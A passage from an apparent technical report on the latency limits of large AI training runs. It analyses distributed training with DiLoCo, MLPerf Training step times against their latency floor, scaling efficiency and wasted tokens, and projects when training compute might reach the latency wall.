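| Steps between synchronisations | Signal delay per step (milliseconds) | Cap from signal delay alone (FLOP) | Cap including layer delays (FLOP) |
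|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 6 × 10³¹ | 1.8 × 10³¹ |
| 10 | 11 | 6 × 10³³ | 5.3 × 10³¹ |
| 30 | 3.7 | 5 × 10³⁴ | 5.9 × 10³¹ |
| 100 | 1.1 | 6 × 10³⁵ | 6.1 × 10³¹ |

If sites synchronise once every 30 steps, the distance between them has almost no effect on the cap. The latency of the model's layers then limits the run, as it would at a single site. A single site could perform 6.2 × 10³¹ FLOP in the same 300 days.

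Bandwidth is a tighter limit than signal delay. Epoch AI gives the time for an all-reduce around the loop as

2 × N × 8/F + 2 × 55 milliseconds,

where N is the number of parameters, at 8 bits each, and F is the bandwidth between neighbouring sites in bits per second. For a 16-trillion-parameter model and one modern switch, which handles 51.2 terabits per second, the data take about 5 seconds. That would cap a 300-day run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Synchronising every 30 steps would raise this cap 30-fold, to about 9 × 10²⁹. Developers can also add fibre and switches. Epoch AI expects 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second to be achievable by 2030, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP even with synchronisation at every step.

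At today's model sizes, signal delay is small compared with the time spent moving data. The slowest network that Charles and colleagues modelled has a bandwidth of 10 gigabits per second and a latency of 10 milliseconds. Sending the gradients of a 10-billion-parameter model over it once, at 16 bits each, takes 16 seconds. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo tolerates delays of several seconds per synchronisation.

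Most published training times for distant sites are calculated from assumed networks rather than measured. The Google test that added replicas partway through a run gives a rough idea of the effect on training time. Doubling the available compute for half of the run's arithmetic would ideally cut the running time to 75% of the original. Douillard and colleagues report 75% for DiLoCo and 102% for ordinary training across distributed locations. Each step of ordinary training must therefore have taken about twice as long while the extra chips were in use, partly because all-reduces were slower and partly because the new chips first needed a copy of the model. DiLoCo's times match the ideal almost exactly at every level of extra compute, so the researchers may have calculated at least some of them rather than measured them.

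*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, describes a Decoupled DiLoCo run that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over real links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model reportedly matched the quality of one trained at a single data centre. A model that small is far from the latency wall, so the run tested whether DiLoCo can cope with slow links, not whether it can raise the cap.

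## What do MLPerf records show about real step times?

Training steps in real runs still take hundreds of times longer than the minimum set by latency. In the best-documented record from MLPerf Training, a public speed test, each step of a 405-billion-parameter model took 1.27 seconds, about 280 times the minimum. Steps in the full training run of Llama 3.1 405B, which used older chips, took about 1,400 times the minimum.

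### A few minutes of training

MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs MLPerf Training and publishes new results about every six months. The benchmark measures how fast systems can train models to a target quality (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*). Chip makers and cloud companies train the same model on the same data and report how many minutes it took. Most have a commercial interest in the results, but the rules are public and other participants review the entries.

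No company trains a large model from beginning to end for the test, because that would take months. MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training* describes how two of the language-model tasks use only a short part of a training run. For GPT-3, which joined the suite in 2022, the organisers trained the model from random weights and saved a checkpoint, a copy of its weights. Every participant continued from that checkpoint until the model reached a set quality. The page gives the length of the early training as 12.6 trillion tokens, probably a slip for 12.6 billion.

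The same method failed for Llama 3.1 405B, which replaced GPT-3 in 2025. The organisers trained the model on 32 billion tokens, but runs that continued from there varied too much in how quickly they improved. They therefore started from Meta's finished model and replaced its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the model has to adapt to a different set of 32,000 tokens. A run stops when the model's prediction error on 5,760 held-out sequences falls to the target. Each participant runs the task three times and reports the median.

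Smaller tasks can start from scratch. According to MLCommons, the Llama 3.1 8B task starts with random weights and ends when the model reaches a perplexity of 3.3.

An MLPerf record covers a tiny part of a normal training run. The fastest Llama 3.1 405B entry lasted 7.07 minutes. At 1.27 seconds per step, it could have completed at most 334 steps, while Meta's own training run took roughly 950,000.

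### The fastest results by round

GPT-3 times on the largest systems, which had over 10,000 chips, fell more than threefold before MLCommons retired the task. The table shows the fastest times since then for the largest language models.

| Round | Model | Chips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5.0 (June 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B | Nvidia Hopper GPUs | 20.8 |
| v5.1 (November 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B | 5,120 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 10 |
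| v6.0 (June 2026) | Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 Nvidia GB200 GPUs | 7.07 |
| v6.0 (June 2026) | DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 Nvidia GB300 GPUs | 2.02 |
| v6.1 (November 2026) | DeepSeek-V3 | 10,240 Nvidia GB300 GPUs | 1.38 |

The first four times come from Nvidia's summaries of each round, and the last comes from IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese news report on the November 2026 results. The chip type in the first row is inferred. Nvidia says its ten-minute record was 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell entry of the previous round, which puts that entry at about 27 minutes. The 20.8-minute record was faster, so it must have used the older Hopper generation.

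DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them. Its record times are shorter than those of Llama 3.1 405B partly because each token needs less than a tenth of the arithmetic. MLCommons (2026) added DeepSeek-V3 because nearly all major new models had adopted sparse designs. Nvidia's (2026) list of the seven tasks in the November 2026 round no longer includes Llama 3.1 405B, so the last record for a large dense model is 7.07 minutes.

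That sequence mixes several kinds of progress. Between June 2025 and June 2026 the time fell by a factor of 2.9, but participants changed the chips, the number of chips and the software, and some moved to 4-bit arithmetic. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* reports that the June 2026 results were the first to name the precision each entry used.

### From minutes to seconds per step

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, set the 7.07-minute record. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, reports that each step took 1.2712 seconds on 8,192 GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so its latency floor is 4 × 126 × 9 microseconds, or about 4.5 milliseconds. Each step in the record run took 280 times as long. At the floor, the 334 steps would have taken about 1.5 seconds in total.

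Even against the shortest step that keeps a pipeline busy, 13.6 milliseconds for this model, the Azure record was 93 times slower.

The post does not give the batch size. Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 405B*, a guide to running the task, describes a setup for 512 H100s with 2,304 sequences per batch, or about 19 million tokens. If Azure had used the same batch size, each of its GPUs would have sustained about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times the rate of Meta's H100s on a large cluster. That is close to the peak speed of a Blackwell GPU at 8-bit precision, so Azure probably used a smaller batch, unless its run relied heavily on 4-bit arithmetic.

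The step times of the other Llama records depend on how many steps they took. If the ten-minute run of 2025 also took 334 steps, each lasted about 1.8 seconds, or 400 times the floor. With smaller batches, it would have taken more steps, each of them shorter.

Most of Azure's 1.27-second step went on arithmetic. The engineers used 64 GPUs in each of 128 racks and kept the communication for tensor, pipeline and context parallelism (which splits long sequences among chips) inside the racks, where NVLink provides the fastest connections. Only data parallelism, whose communication overlaps with the backward pass, used the slower network between racks. As a result, communication between racks added only about 20 milliseconds to each step, or 1.6% of its duration.

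Those 20 milliseconds are more than four times the latency floor for a whole step. They are negligible in a 1.27-second step, but a run could not get close to the floor without reducing them.

### Steps in full training runs

Production runs are even farther from the floor. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s for most of the run, with about 16.8 million tokens per batch, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts the speed of each GPU at about 400 trillion FLOP per second. The time per step follows from these figures:

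1. One step takes 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million, or about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
2. The cluster performs 16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
3. Each step therefore takes about 6.2 seconds.

At that speed, 950,000 steps take 69 days, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure of about two months.

The Falcon team's documentation allows a similar estimate. One step of Falcon-180B needed about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even if all 4,096 of its A100s had run at their peak 16-bit speed, a step would have taken 3.5 seconds.

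| Run | Tokens per batch | Seconds per step | Latency floor (milliseconds) | Multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's MLPerf record | not published | 1.27 | 4.5 | 280 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, full run | 16.8 million | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1,400 |
| Falcon-180B, full run | 4.2 million | at least 3.5 | 2.9 | at least 1,200 |

Falcon-180B's individual multiplications took about a millisecond each, only 100 times their minimum time. The rest of the gap between the real and minimum step times comes from the pipeline, because each group of chips processed many microbatches in every step.

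The two full runs took similar numbers of steps, although Llama 3.1 405B used ten times as much compute. Meta's batch was four times as large, which accounted for most of the increase. If developers can keep enlarging their batches at this rate, step times will stay in the range of seconds and runs will not get much closer to the latency wall. Falling step times in production runs would be the first sign that batches were no longer growing fast enough.

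Meta's steps were 1,400 times longer than the minimum. If Meta could shorten them to the minimum and keep the same batch, depth, training time and tokens per parameter, training compute would rise about 1.9 million times, from 4 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10³¹ FLOP, because compute grows with the square of the number of steps. This is higher than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 2 × 10³¹ FLOP mainly because Meta's batch was four times as large as theirs.

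### Why doubling the chips does not halve the time

Adding chips speeds up the MLPerf tasks by less and less. This table compares entries that used the same type of chip in the same round.

| Model and chip | Growth in the number of chips | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Blackwell | 2,560 to 5,120 (2 times) | 1.9 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 512 to 2,048 (4 times) | 3.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 2,048 to 4,096 (2 times) | 1.6 times |
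| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 4,096 to 8,192 (2 times) | 1.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, Google Ironwood | 2,048 to 4,096 (2 times) | 1.9 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, Google Ironwood | 4,096 to 8,192 (2 times) | 1.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | 1,024 to 10,240 (10 times) | 5.8 times |

The GB200 speed-ups are calculated from times in Hardwareluxx's article, which mislabels minutes as seconds. The 2,560-GPU time for Llama 3.1 405B comes from Particle.news' *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training v5.1 With Blackwell Ultra*, and the other DeepSeek-V3 times come from IT之家.

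Companies tend to quote scaling efficiency for the range where scaling still works well. Google reports 96% efficiency for its Ironwood chips at up to 4,096 chips, but the next doubling was only 77% efficient. Nvidia's figure of more than 97% for its new Vera Rubin chips covers only the range from 256 to 1,024 GPUs.

Several things could cause the shortfall. Larger clusters usually train on larger batches, which take more tokens in total to reach the target. Communication also takes up more of each step as chips receive smaller pieces of work. Some tasks, such as checking whether the model has reached the target, take the same time on any cluster, and a run can stop only after one of these checks.

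The GB200 results fit Amdahl's law closely. A fixed 1.85 minutes plus a part inversely proportional to the number of GPUs reproduces the times at 4,096 and 8,192 GPUs. The same formula predicts 7.82 minutes for 2,048 GPUs and 25.8 minutes for 512, and the actual times were 7.84 and 27.6 minutes. At 8,192 GPUs, the fixed part accounts for more than half of the run.

Wasted tokens would produce the same curve as a fixed amount of overhead. If each chip always processes the same number of tokens per step, the step time stays constant and the batch grows with the cluster, so the training time levels off as the number of steps falls towards its minimum. Telling the two apart requires the number of samples each run processed, as well as its training time and chip count.

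Still, the fit gives an upper bound on how many tokens the record run could have wasted. If the whole fixed part came from oversized batches, the run on 8,192 GB200s used a batch about 1.2 times the critical size and processed 2.2 times the minimum number of tokens. If some of the fixed part was overhead, the run wasted fewer tokens.

For Llama 3.1 405B, slow communication seems to be a minor cause. In Azure's test, each step took 1.2734 seconds on 7,168 GPUs and 1.2712 seconds on 8,192, with the same work per GPU. Azure's post reports this as 99.8% efficiency, although the larger cluster was slightly faster. Any shortfall in Azure's total time between those two cluster sizes must therefore have come from extra tokens or fixed overhead.

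Latency is unlikely to be the cause in the DeepSeek-V3 results. That model has 61 layers, so its shortest possible step takes about 2.2 milliseconds. A run would need about 50,000 steps that short to fill even the fixed 1.85 minutes.

### Checking for wasted tokens

MLPerf's organisers train a reference version of each model at several batch sizes and record how many samples it takes to reach the target. Dell Technologies, which enters the competition, explains that a checking program compares each entry's convergence with these "reference convergence points". For batch sizes between two points, the program interpolates. If an entry needs suspiciously few samples, the organisers can reject it or scale up its time.

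The points separate the number of samples a model needs from the speed of the hardware. Suppose the reference model needs 100,000 sequences to reach the target quality with 1,000 per batch, and 150,000 with 4,000 per batch. The number of steps falls from 100 to 37.5. If a company uses four times as many chips to process the larger batch in the same time per step, training finishes only about 2.7 times as fast, and the chips do 50% more arithmetic in total.

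These points are weaker evidence about the critical batch size of a frontier run than they may appear. MLCommons fixes most training settings and supplies a formula for the learning rate at each batch size. Research estimates of critical batch size instead search for the best learning rate at each batch size, so the reference points could make large batches look more wasteful than they need to be. The Llama 3.1 405B task also starts from a finished model that is adjusting to a new tokenizer, so its gradients may contain a different mix of signal and noise from those of a model learning from ordinary text from scratch.

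The test also favors a company that uses twice as many tokens to finish ten seconds earlier, whereas a developer paying for a three-month run would usually prefer the cheaper option.

### How far the largest runs are from the wall

The largest training runs with published estimates used tens of thousands of times less compute than the latency wall allows. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and some later models probably used more.

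The next table shows how long growth from that starting point would take to reach three of the limits given by Epoch AI and by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. It uses the growth rate Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite, 4.2 times a year.

| Limit | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years of growth | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient-scaling limit for H100s | 2 × 10²⁸ | 40 | 2.6 | early 2028 |
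| Wall for a two-month run, communication across nodes | 7 × 10²⁹ | 1,400 | 5 | mid-2030 |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's wall | 2 × 10³¹ | 40,000 | 7.4 | late 2032 |

The last date is about a year later than the one Erdil and Schneider-Joseph gave in 2024, and slower growth would push it back further. If the largest runs use 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, as Epoch AI projects, compute will have grown only about threefold a year since Grok 4. At that rate it would reach 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in about 2035.

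The calculation counts all of a model's training compute as pretraining, the long run on existing text that the wall applies to. Grok 4's total includes a large amount of reinforcement learning, so its pretraining run is further from the wall than it appears in the table.

New chips also bring step times closer to the floor. Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03. If every new generation halved the step time for the same model on the same number of chips, Azure's 1.27-second step would reach the floor after about eight generations. But developers have generally used faster chips to train larger models, which lengthens the step again.

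### Runs a thousand times larger

MLPerf records give little evidence of how a run with a thousand times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would behave. If that run followed the Chinchilla rule, used batches of 4 million tokens and had to finish in three months, each step could take at most 88 milliseconds. Azure's steps spent 20 milliseconds waiting for the network between racks, which would be nearly a quarter of that time. A batch four times as large would reduce the share to about 6%.

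Even this comparison is generous, because the 20 milliseconds come from a model small enough that all its tensor-parallel sums stay inside a rack. At the latency wall, those sums would have to cross the slower network between racks, and no MLPerf entry has tested that arrangement.

Azure's stable step time doesn't show where latency becomes the limit either, because each GPU always had the same amount of work. To find that point, a company would have to submit MLPerf runs of the same model with the same batch size on more and more chips until its step time stopped falling.

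Short runs also avoid most hardware failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, 8,192 GPUs would have one about every 220 minutes, so a seven-minute run has only about a 3% chance of being interrupted. Even if one of three attempts were interrupted, the median would still come from an uninterrupted run.

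Later rounds will be harder to compare with the published estimates of the wall, which mostly describe dense models. With Llama 3.1 405B gone, the largest dense language model in the suite is Llama 2 70B, and participants only fine-tune it, training a small number of added weights. The largest remaining pretraining task uses DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, and how sparsity affects the wall is still unsettled.
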